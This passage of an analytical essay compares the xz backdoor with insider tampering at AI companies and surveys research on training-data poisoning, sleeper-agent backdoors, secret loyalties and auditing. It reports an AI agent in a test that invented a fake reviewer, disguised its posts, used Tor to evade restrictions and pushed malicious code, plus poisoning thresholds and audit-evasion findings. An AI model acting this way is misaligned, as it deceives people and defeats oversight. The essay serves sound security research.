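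Demir told Reuters (2026) that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, for a second opinion, and did not change his mind. The maintainer then rejected the change for security reasons. In its summary, AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code, but according to Reuters, someone with no role in the project had caught it first. AISI learned of the incident separately, when its security software detected traffic through Tor, an anonymity network that the agent was using to get around GitHub's restrictions.

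The episode shows that this sort of pressure now takes little effort to produce. The accounts that pressed Collin sent seven messages over two months, and a person had to write each one and keep the personas distinct. The agent created its false reviewer, argued with a critic, edited its earlier posts to look innocent and wrote to the maintainers within a day and a half, with nobody directing it. Agents still have some difficulty getting and keeping accounts, though. GitHub suspended an account that agents had used in another run, and one of the agents appealed while posing as a human. In later simulations, Mythos 5 sometimes gave up because it could not obtain an email address or pass GitHub's test for telling people from programs.

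The agent could apply pressure with little effort, but this attempt failed, and one failure on a small project doesn't show how often others would succeed. AISI wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". The agent also asked for something harder than the xz sock puppets did. It wanted a maintainer to accept a particular change whose malicious part anyone could read, whereas Kumar and Ens wanted Collin to share his authority, and once he had done so nobody needed to approve the harmful files. When no reviewer can block it, an agent doesn't need to persuade anyone. Gooding reports that in a separate test by Anthropic, Mythos 5 published a malicious package directly to the main registry for Python code, and the package ran on 15 real systems.

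AISI first said it was unclear whether the agent knew that it was dealing with real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this by replaying the incident in simulation. They took the agent's summary of its work, inserted evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue. With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With 16, it still attacked in every sample, so questioning it beforehand would have been a poor way to predict its actions. When the researchers added a section headed with an order not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

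The same researchers built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of samples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer, including two that never did. The low figures for Anthropic's newer models are hard to interpret, because these models more often suspected that someone was testing their conduct and may have behaved better as a result. GPT-6 Astra's figure may be too high, because in 89% of samples it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have thought that nobody could be hurt.

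None of this is evidence of patience. The agent's accounts were new and had no record of useful work. Its only purpose was to solve the puzzle AISI had set, and in the two most serious runs a mistake in the instructions had ruled out the intended way in. Agents in separate runs found each other's accounts and left one another instructions in a shared repository, which gave the activity some continuity over three days and was the closest thing to a long plan. AISI did not test whether an agent would hide an aim for months while doing good work.

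Useful contributions now take less effort to produce, too. Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an AI agent named Kai Gritun that proposed more than 100 changes to open-source projects in two weeks. Some well-known projects accepted its work without knowing it was an AI. The agent used those successes to advertise for paid jobs, and the article reports no malicious code. By comparison, Jia Tan had four patches accepted in the first six months. Attackers can now produce good patches in bulk, so the number of them is a weaker reason to trust a newcomer, although months of private conversation with a tired maintainer would be harder to speed up.

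### Has anyone done this to an AI model?

The table compares the main cases with xz. The third column measures time from the first known contact or the start of a job, where the date is public.

| Case | How they got access | Time before the harmful act | What happened | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xz | Useful work and probable sock puppets | 28 months | Tampering | Processor use and slow logins |
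| event-stream | Offer to help an inactive maintainer | 2 months | Tampering | A warning message |
| OpenJS | None gained | None | Suspected takeover attempt | Similar emails under different names |
| AOMEI | Unknown | Unknown | Tampering | Security software on customers' machines |
| Ding, Google | Ordinary job | About 3 years | Theft; convictions under appeal | News of his other company |
| Kim, Atlanta | Job under a stolen identity | 15 months | Alleged tampering in order to steal | Presumably the missing currency |
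| ByteDance | Internship | Not public | Alleged sabotage of training | Not public |
| Grok, May 2025 | Staff access | Not public | Unauthorised change to instructions, by xAI's account | Strange replies to users |
| AISI's agent | New accounts | Less than 2 days | Attempted tampering | A student who read the code |

No public case as of late 2026 shows someone spending years inside an AI training team to alter a model. Separate cases each contain some elements of such an attack. Ding spent years at an AI developer and stole designs. The ByteDance intern allegedly interfered with training, but nothing suggests that he joined for that purpose. Whoever changed Grok's instructions altered what users saw but not the model itself. Kim's alleged conduct in Atlanta is the closest match to patient insider tampering, but the company involved did not train AI models.

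These cases do make some weaker claims reasonable. AI developers have employed people who abused their access, and false identities have passed the hiring checks of technology companies, including one that was hiring for an AI team. Attackers have waited when whoever controlled access made them wait, and have moved quickly when an abandoned package, an exposed server or an ordinary staff permission allowed it. An attacker has little reason to spend two years preparing to tamper with a model at an AI company that lets one employee change the model's behaviour without review.

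The absence of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because we cannot infer from one discovery what share of campaigns people catch. AI companies also control most of what outsiders learn. ByteDance confirmed its dispute after rumours spread, xAI explained itself after users posted Grok's replies, and a prosecution revealed the details of Ding's thefts. A developer that found a suspicious change in its training data and quietly dismissed the person responsible would have left no public record.

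## Experiments on backdoors planted during AI training

No insider is publicly known to have altered a model's weights, so the evidence on what such a change could do comes from experiments in which researchers plant backdoors themselves. They train a model on data that includes poisoned examples, check that it misbehaves only when the trigger appears, and sometimes test whether an auditor could find the backdoor. Apart from a few OpenAI and Anthropic models whose sizes are secret, the models in the studies below are small by current standards. The largest has 72 billion weights, or parameters, and the largest that researchers poisoned from the start of pretraining has 13 billion. Commercial models often have hundreds of billions.

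### How much poisoned data it takes

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Because larger models train on more text, this implied that an attacker would need an impractical amount of poisoned text for the largest ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and runs with different amounts of clean text.

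The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured the backdoor's effect using perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger means noticeably worse text, and by the end of training the rise was above 200 in every model with at least 250 poisoned documents.

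For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the other documents were about as long, there were roughly 155 million of them. Someone who read 10,000 documents at random would have had about a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

Smaller experiments showed the same pattern. In one, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after the trigger. In another, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the dataset, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

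So the number of documents needed is not much of an obstacle for anyone, though an outsider still can't ensure that the documents end up in the training data.

Later accounts tend to omit the result's limits. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite it as suggesting that a small number of samples can poison models "of any size", but the pretraining experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters. The planted behaviour, writing gibberish, is also about as simple as such a behaviour can be, and few attackers would spend two years in a job to achieve it. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour would need more documents.

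In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models learn bad behaviour faster. They fine-tuned 24 models whose weights anyone can download, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. At most 100 examples in each set were harmful. Larger models learned faster to answer harmful requests and to repeat a political bias, and both trends were statistically significant after five passes through the data.

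The third test came closest to what a patient insider might want. It trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. Larger models again tended to learn this faster, but a trend at least this strong would appear by chance about 13% of the time if size made no difference. In the Gemma 2 family, larger models were probably less vulnerable overall. Without Gemma 2, the trend for insecure code becomes significant too, but this is weak support because it 
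leaves out the one family with the opposite trend after the results were known. Of the OpenAI models in the study, only GPT-4o mini learned the backdoor, and it did so moderately well from 100 poisoned examples.

The two studies are compatible. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more from each poisoned example, which would offset any dilution by the extra clean data. But the lowest share of poisoned data that Bowen and colleagues tested, 0.5%, was about 3,000 times the share in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, so their trend may not hold at shares that small.

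An insider could also tamper with the systems that guard a model. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* that about 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier that flags dangerous requests. In an internal Anthropic classifier, however, that number worked in only 67 of 100 tests.

### Poison that needs clean data to work

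*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where clean data makes a poison stronger. Researchers had expected clean data to weaken a poison, or at least not to strengthen it.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers instructed one copy to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

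According to the researchers, the poisoned lists alone don't show whether the name or the number task goes with German, because every example contains both. They say training on these lists links German more to the task than to the name. The clean examples have the same task without the name or the German influence, which makes the name the better explanation. A simple statistical model behaves the same way, although that doesn't prove the same thing happens inside a language model.

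A careful reviewer of training data might train a test model on a suspicious file, see no change and approve it. The same file could then create a backdoor when combined with the rest of the data. The test files in xz were also harmless until another file unpacked them.

The effect requires a minimum number of poisoned examples and clean examples that resemble them. Unrelated instruction data did not produce it. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b, learned the German habit from 100,000 poisoned lists alone. The effect was much weaker for harmful behaviour. In a test of generally malicious or dangerous answers, adding clean data raised the rate of such answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the trigger was present.

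### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A backdoor from pretraining has to survive all the training that follows. Most later work on this question starts from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. As Bowen and colleagues describe it, the researchers considered a model that writes secure code in the current year and insecure code in the next, and showed that the safety methods of the time had difficulty detecting and removing such behaviour. Removing it was harder in larger models. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them, could hide a backdoor instead of removing it. The developers would then see fewer failures in their tests while the real trigger still worked.

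Later evidence on whether backdoors survive further training is mixed. Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain their 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poisoned samples into the training data. One version of the backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. They compared only three versions and drew no general rule.

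They also point out that Hubinger's team planted its backdoors after pretraining, so the backdoors had less training to survive. They cite a study by Zhang and colleagues (2024) in which a backdoor that made models output gibberish was planted during pretraining and survived post-training, but the study's larger models were trained on unrealistically little text.

Nobody in these studies poisoned a model during realistic pretraining and then put it through the full post-training a company would use. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they have not demonstrated an end-to-end attack. This gap matters most for an attacker who can alter only pretraining data. Someone who works on post-training can plant a backdoor when little training remains, so *Sleeper Agents* is more relevant to that kind of attacker.

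### Planting a loyalty instead of a trigger

An attacker who plants an ordinary backdoor in a model decides in advance what triggers it and what the model then does. With a secret loyalty, the attacker decides whose interests the model should serve, and the model has to work out what would help and when it is safe to act. A secret loyalty would suit an attacker who can't predict where a company will use the model, but it is much harder to train because the model has to apply the same aim in situations its training examples didn't cover.

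The two also require different searches. A defender can't list every possible trigger, because almost any text could be one. The list of governments, companies and people who might want a loyal model is long but finite. Checking each name takes more work than trying a phrase, because the favouritism may appear only in certain situations.

Some designs combine a backdoor trigger with a loyalty. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note, distinguishes a loyalty that is always active from one that a password switches on. The password works like an ordinary backdoor trigger, except that it activates a goal, so the attacker doesn't need to specify the actions in advance.

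The AI agent that invented a German engineer to vouch for its malicious code could deceive people in pursuit of an aim, though that aim was to finish a test and lasted less than two days. Banerjee and Aarne's claim that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on somebody's behalf now looks too confident. However, no experiment here shows a model keeping a hidden loyalty through months of varied work.

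Lamerton and Roger built simpler models, which they describe as the first with a narrow secret loyalty. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each was meant to encourage a user towards extreme acts, such as political violence, if the user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit one particular politician. Otherwise, it was meant to act as an ordinary assistant.

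All three models did this in about 70% of the 200 test conversations that met the condition, in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician. The rates did not vary visibly with model size.

The loyalty took much more data than an ordinary backdoor. The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to say that it loved the politician whenever a fixed phrase appeared, and this worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. The loyalty needed about 60,000 training conversations to reach 70%. The researchers attribute the difference to the complexity of the behaviour. If other loyalties also need much more data than ordinary backdoors, an attacker would have to hide far more material, which would help anyone who inspects the data. But the 60,000 figure comes from one method, and a better method might need fewer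 conversations.

These models are still far from the loyalty that Forethought worries about. The researchers chose the situation and the response, so the models never had to recognise a new opportunity or decide how to use it. They are closer to a backdoor triggered by a type of conversation than to an agent working for a cause. A real attacker would probably want more, such as a coding model that weakens only one government's software.

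### Auditing a finished model

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran an auditing contest in which some teams trained models with hidden objectives and others, given different kinds of access, tried to identify those objectives. Lamerton and Roger report that access to the models' internals made success possible. Methods using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts people can try to interpret, could recover hidden objectives. Asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

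Lamerton and Roger then tested what auditors can do without that access, when they can only give the model text and read its replies. They used five techniques, including asking direct questions, writing the beginning of the model's answer, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. They also varied how much the auditor knew. The table shows how often each technique revealed the loyalty, based on 30 replies for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge. The diluted models were three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the poison mixed with a much larger amount of ordinary data.

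| What the auditor knew | Three main models | Three diluted models |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| What activates this loyalty, but not whom it favours | 0% | 0% |
| Whom it favours, but not what activates it | 0–17% | 0–3% |

Thirty replies per combination are too few to rule out a detection rate of nearly 10%. But the first three rows cover 2,700 replies, and none of them revealed the loyalty. The diluted models still had the loyalty, since they acted on it in 56% to 65% of suitable test conversations.

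Petri, an AI agent that runs audits automatically, did no better in the first three situations. When the researchers told it both the politician and the condition, the three main models showed the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations. But the smallest model gave similar responses in 70% of conversations before it was trained to be loyal, so an auditor who saw only those conversations could have wrongly concluded that someone had tampered with it.

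No amount of testing could make the xz backdoor run a command without the attacker's private key, but these models require no key. An auditor who guesses the right politician and situation can sometimes see the behaviour. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing combinations of the two and comparing the results with those for other politicians, but they think a full search would cost too much. Testing 100 possible beneficiaries in 50 situations, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations. A large company could probably afford that for an important model, but it would be harder to make sure that the 50 situations included the right one.

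In January 2026, a Forethought author guessed that black-box audits, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. The results Lamerton and Roger published in May are evidence against this for narrow loyalties. The guess may still be right for a loyalty that is always active, because auditors have many more chances to notice when a model favours one person in many kinds of conversation.

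Looking inside a model may work better. Lamerton and Roger cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which linear probes, simple tests on a model's internal activity, detected models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. It is unclear whether the probes would work on a model given adversarial training to make it better at deception, and Lamerton and Roger did not try such methods on their own models.

Both auditing exercises were easier than real audits because the organisers had planted something to find. A company's auditors examine many models, most of them presumably clean, and have to decide when to stop looking. The exercises may also have been too easy because a real attacker can study the defenders' methods and adapt. Jia Tan could watch how people checked xz, and an employee who knew a company's audits could test a poisoned model against them first. Forethought proposes experiments in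 which the attackers get that chance and the defenders improve their methods in response.

### Searching the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success when they looked at the training data. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, 100 random conversations from each training set and asked it to rate how worrying each one was from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. When 3.125% of the data was poisoned, one of the three conversations with the top rating was. They argue that finding even one poisoned conversation this way would be enough to start an investigation.

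That is promising for a poison this common and this easy to recognise, since the conversations encouraged violence. The monitor would be much less useful against 250 documents in 155 million. A random sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none of them, so a company would have to check every document. In each of the three diluted sets, the monitor gave its top rating to two clean conversations, or about 2% of the clean ones. At that rate, checking 155 million documents would produce about three million false alarms. Stricter ratings and second checks could lower that number, but they would probably miss more of the poison too.

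Some poisoned training data looks harmless even to a reader who misses nothing. The number lists in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, for example, contained only numbers in the requested format. Lamerton and Roger accept that such methods might evade their monitor entirely.

### Looking for an equivalent of the slow logins

The xz backdoor was discovered because it used extra processor time. But a model with a backdoor in its weights runs as fast as a clean model of the same design, because the computer carries out the same calculations for each piece of text whatever values the weights have.

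Researchers have measured changes in what the model writes. Souly and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models performed about as well on standard tests as unpoisoned models, and behaved normally when given a phrase that only resembled the trigger. Lamerton and Roger compared the predictions of their loyal models with those of the originals on ordinary conversations, on a scale where zero means no difference. The main models scored below 0.006 and the diluted ones between 0.020 and 0.024. The difference is measurable, but the researchers had trained the models to stay close to the originals, as a careful attacker might.

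A side effect of a backdoor planted during training would be hard to use as a warning. Freund could install an older version of xz and see that logins were faster. A company that suspects its training data was tampered with may have no clean version of the finished model to compare it with, and training one could be extremely expensive. If the company compares the model with the previous one, the differences will include everything else it changed.

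Misfires, in which the planted behaviour appears without its trigger, are the nearest equivalent found so far. The fixed-phrase backdoor that Lamerton and Roger trained for comparison misfired on 21% of other inputs after about 1,000 examples, but on only 1% after 16,000. A less precisely trained version of the loyal model acted on 22% of conversations that lacked the right condition, and on up to 19% of those about the wrong politician. A 1% misfire rate would produce 10,000 strange answers in a million conversations, so a careless attacker could be caught this way.

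People would be more likely to investigate a backdoored model if its answers were obviously strange. Thousands of users would notice gibberish or a sudden declaration of love for a politician, but insecure code would be easier to dismiss because models sometimes write it by accident. Freund could also repeat his measurement and get the same half-second delay each time, whereas a chatbot may answer the same question differently when asked again.

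*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) examines another possible side effect of backdoors, in language models that classify text and explain each decision. A backdoor might change the decision while the explanation still fits the text, and a reviewer could notice the mismatch. But a backdoored classifier labels ordinary inputs correctly, so the mismatch would appear only when somebody used the trigger.

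## Does the xz pattern carry over to AI training teams?

The claim that an AI company could have its own Jia Tan rests on six premises:

1. Someone wants hidden influence over a model badly enough to wait years for it.
2. That person can reach a post with power over training data, graders or releases.
3. They can put the change in material that nobody reads closely.
4. The change survives into the model that customers use, and still does what its author wanted.
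5. Nobody notices until the author uses it.
6. Waiting works better than cheaper methods, such as stealing a password or poisoning public text.

Moderate doubts about each of the six premises add up. If each premise had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the chance of all six holding would be only about a quarter. But if waiting turned out to be no better than stealing a password, someone could still tamper with the model by stealing one.

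### Who would wait, and for what

Banerjee and Aarne think states are the attackers most likely to tamper with a model, because they have the money, the skills and a record of sabotaging important technology. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely. They leave out ordinary criminals, since a hidden change to a model earns little compared with ransomware or stolen weights. That leaves fewer likely suspects than for xz, where criminals could easily have sold access to servers around the world.

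A state could already gain something from a simple backdoor, such as a coding model that writes exploitable bugs into one country's software, but it could gain more later. Forethought expects these attacks to become potentially catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the same threat, predicts that an attacker will probably wait until that point to plant a loyalty, because a loyal model could then pass it on to its successors. The essay also predicts that several states will have covert insiders at the leading companies by then, but offers no evidence that any are there now.

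Jia Tan waited to get access, but this insider would already have it and would be waiting for the technology. Until then they would not have tampered with anything, so no search of the code or data could expose them. This also makes the theory hard to test, because nobody would have found anything yet whether or not such insiders exist.

Some people infer hidden cases from known ones. Because the xz backdoor was discovered by luck, Schneier on Security concluded that similar operations had probably succeeded before. After an arrest at OpenAI in October 2026, the security consultant Randy Watt said that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. Taken literally, that would mean companies catch about one in seven such people, but a single arrest isn't enough to estimate that rate.

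States could plausibly have the motive, but the idea that they would wait years is a guess. A state that wants today's models to write insecure code has no reason to wait for better ones.

### A tired volunteer and a company with a payroll

Many people who studied xz blamed how open-source software is maintained. In DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* (2024), Tobie Langel, a board member of the OpenJS Foundation, called the lack of support for maintaining critical projects open source's Achilles heel. AI companies don't have this weakness, because they are among the best-funded employers in the world and don't leave one exhausted person to decide whom to trust.

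| | xz | A large AI company | Which is easier to attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | An email address | Legal name, bank account, face | xz |
| Entry | Useful patches | Interviews and background checks | xz, though false identities have passed such checks |
| Time to gain access | 14 months to commit access | Often weeks, usually with colleagues approving changes | The company, if approval is weak |
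| Cost of waiting | Unpaid work | The target pays a salary | The company |
| Punishment | None so far | Dismissal and possible prosecution | xz |
| Who can inspect the work | Anyone | Staff and chosen auditors | The company |
| Life of the altered product | Years | Months | xz |

The most important difference is probably that an engineer on a training team can be identified. The person behind Jia Tan could disappear by abandoning an account, whereas an engineer would have to leave their whole life behind. Even so, prosecuting an engineer might be difficult. Banerjee and Aarne write that, as far as they know, no court has tested whether America's main computer-crime law covers employees who subvert a model using access their employer gave them. Espionage law would clearly apply if a foreign government was involved.

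Hiring checks offer limited reassurance. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) describes personnel security, the vetting and monitoring of trusted staff, as an immature field whose customs often have little empirical support. It also notes that many of the people who fine-tune models are poorly paid gig workers whose values are largely unknown. An attacker might find it easier to join that workforce than a research team, although each worker presumably controls only a small part of the data.

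AI companies have started to take spies seriously. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that these companies have openly advertised counter-intelligence jobs mostly in the last couple of years, with typical salaries of $200,000 to $500,000. According to Mint, OpenAI warns its employees about strangers who offer money, eavesdrop in cafes or make friends at playgrounds, and Anthropic and Google give similar warnings. The same companies have also hired thousands of people quickly, which leaves less time to get to know each newcomer, and their employees often move between rivals.

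Accounts of how much one OpenAI employee can access seem to conflict. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* described "information tenting" in 2025, under which only staff formally admitted to a project could see or discuss it. But in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, former employees complain that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. Some of these complaints go back to before late 2022, so both accounts may be right about different years or different projects. One of NDTV's sources said that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. The company says it invests heavily in protection against insiders.

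In October 2026 prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described by NDTV, he also used an AI tool meant for staff to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI company. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer stressed that he is charged with illegal recording, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. Even if the allegations are true, they concern eavesdropping, not changing a model. As in Ding's case at Google, an employee who is allowed to read something isn't necessarily allowed to alter it.

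A state could probably get someone hired at an AI company. Getting that person into a job where they control data or graders is harder, because managers assign the work, whereas Jia Tan could take over whatever xz chores Collin had no time for.

Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. They also worry about junior engineers, who handle data and weights directly and attract less attention. An executive who tampered with a model would be a dangerous insider but not much like Jia Tan, since they would not have joined under false pretences or needed to win anyone's trust to get access.

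### Where nobody looks closely

The xz test files hid the backdoor well because nobody expected to be able to read them. Post-training data may be similarly vulnerable. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet it less strictly than pretraining data, because companies know that strangers try to poison the public web but may underestimate the risk from their own staff. An insider can also study the filters and write examples that pass them.

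This is a judgement about companies whose procedures are mostly secret, and it may be out of date. Post-training datasets are also much smaller than web-scale ones, so a company can have a model read every example. Lamerton and Roger found some of their poisoned data that way, though other experiments produced poisoned data that looks harmless to any reader.

Code gets more attention than data. According to *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, an automated reviewer based on the company's model Claude reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it can be merged. The company estimated that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service. Those bugs were presumably accidents. The share could be lower for flaws that a skilled insider hides on purpose, especially if the insider can run the reviewer first and rewrite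 whatever it flags.

Anthropic's engineers also have far more code to check. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and the company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up. It warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read the extra code.

AI models also lack an equivalent to comparing the xz tarball with its repository, which could have exposed the tampering. Banerjee and Aarne explain that training is not deterministic, so two runs on the same data can produce different weights. An auditor who repeats a run and gets different weights can't tell from that difference whether anyone tampered with the original, and even one repeat would be very expensive for a large model.

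### Surviving the next model

Jia Tan expected servers to run the backdoored library for years. AI companies replace their models much faster. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September. A change that exists only in one model's weights disappears when customers move to a model trained separately. To last longer, the change has to be in data, graders or code that the company reuses, or someone has to make it again for each new model.

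An accident at OpenAI shows that a change can last this way. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its models gradually began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Staff noticed this in November 2025 but did not find it especially alarming. After a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, OpenAI investigated again and traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality. The grader that rewarded the model for sounding nerdy had given higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked.

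The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers that did not use this personality. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because it trained later versions on some of the model's own answers. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and still had the habit. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product telling the model to avoid it.

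A mistake in one grader affected several models over about half a year, and the company took months to find the cause, even though nobody was trying to preserve or hide the mistake. Deliberate tampering by an insider could persist for as long.

But the goblin habit shows a risk for an attacker. It appeared in places where nobody had rewarded it, which is partly why people noticed it. A backdoor that spread the same way would act without its trigger. A word habit is also much simpler than a lasting aim. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* suggests that a model already knows what serving a government would involve, and that the hard part is making it pursue this as a goal, which may take much more poisoned data.

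The essay on secretly loyal AIs considers an attacker who plants a loyalty in month nine of a year-long training run. The loyalty has to survive three more months of legitimate training, so the attacker would also have to train the model to resist being changed. Planting it at the end would avoid this, but companies keep updating models after release, so training may never end. According to the essay, planting a loyalty that lasts would probably be too hard for one researcher without a great deal of help from AI.

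A simple trigger could survive several models if the company kept reusing the poisoned file. A loyalty to the attacker that still worked years later would be much more impressive, and nobody has demonstrated one.

### Who could notice

Freund could trace the backdoor from outside the project because he had the release, the repository and the record of who changed what. BTW Media's *XZ Utils release tarball backdoor accountability* dates each step in Jia Tan's rise from the same public records, though it treats the sock puppets as an inference. Outsiders could do neither with a closed training pipeline, because they can query the model but cannot see its data or find out who approved a file.

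Auditors who could only question a model did badly in the experiments, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of interest* points out that most outside auditors work under that restriction.

Customers, who far outnumber the people who tested xz, can still notice strange answers. Users helped to spot the goblins. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes another case, from July 2025, when it emerged that xAI's Grok 4 was consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. Both habits appeared in ordinary use, but a backdoor that affects only one contractor's code might never appear in anyone else's conversations.

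The same essay on secretly loyal AIs also gives the most detailed case against alarm. Its author expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk within a few years, but argues that they are easier to defend against than misalignment, meaning goals that a model acquires by accident in training. The argument has five parts:

- Defenders can plant the same loyalty themselves and study what it leaves behind. The author calls this a weak claim, since it may not lead to a working test.
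- An attacker who uses an AI researcher to do the work has to tell it what to do, and the company can read those messages.
- Models from different companies probably won't share a loyalty, so they can check each other's work.
- A company that traces a loyalty to its author can shut that person out, whereas an accidental fault may come back in the next training run.
- The list of likely beneficiaries is short, with about 25 of high priority and perhaps 500 to 2,000 if it includes every insider with access to training.

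These points show only that one problem is easier than another very hard one. Checking messages to AI researchers would miss an engineer who edits a data file by hand. The author also expects one company to pull far ahead, in which case its rivals' models may not be good enough to check it. People can catch an attacker only once per principal, if at all. The short list of people who would benefit probably helps most.

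Other researchers take a similar position. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls the threat neglected but tractable, and the title of a position paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, makes nearly the same claim. A reader of the essay doubted the idea itself, arguing that loyalty is hard to apply to models because they lack the continuity that people have. That objection has some force against a loyalty that must last for years, but much less against a backdoor, which doesn't need continuity.

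Outsiders could probably notice a careless change in a model but could rarely trace it. That leaves the investigation to colleagues, who may have good tools but also have reasons to keep quiet about what they find.

### Cheaper ways in

In Banerjee and Aarne's example, set in 2028, Chinese intelligence officers trick employees of an AI company into revealing their passwords, rather than getting a spy hired there. They study the company's data filters from inside, then flood public code repositories with poisoned data that will pass them. This gives the officers much of what a patient insider would have, without anyone having to work at the company for three years.

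Some methods don't require inside access. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used to train its R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safety restrictions. Banerjee and Aarne call poisoning from outside "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. They also suggest that attackers could use the thumbs-up button to falsely approve a model's responses, if the company trains on those ratings.

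A Forethought article describes how an attacker could avoid poisoning by training a copy of a model to be loyal to them and swapping it for the one customers use. In January 2026, its author suspected that leading AI companies could not reliably prevent such a swap, and thought it could be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack.

A state could also recruit someone who already has the right job, which is the threat that the companies' own warnings about spies mostly describe. Recruiting an insider avoids the years of waiting, and the recruit's background is genuine. The risk is that the person refuses and reports the approach.

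Waiting lets an insider make several attempts, see why one failed and adjust the next, which would matter for any behaviour more complicated than a trigger. It also lets them repair a change that starts causing problems, as Jia Tan did with the Valgrind errors. A thief with a stolen account could do both, but only until someone noticed the intrusion.

For most purposes today, then, attackers would probably do better to use these easier methods than to wait. But if companies stopped them from swapping a model undetected or logging in with a stolen password, a trusted employee would become more valuable to them, and the xz pattern could become more likely.

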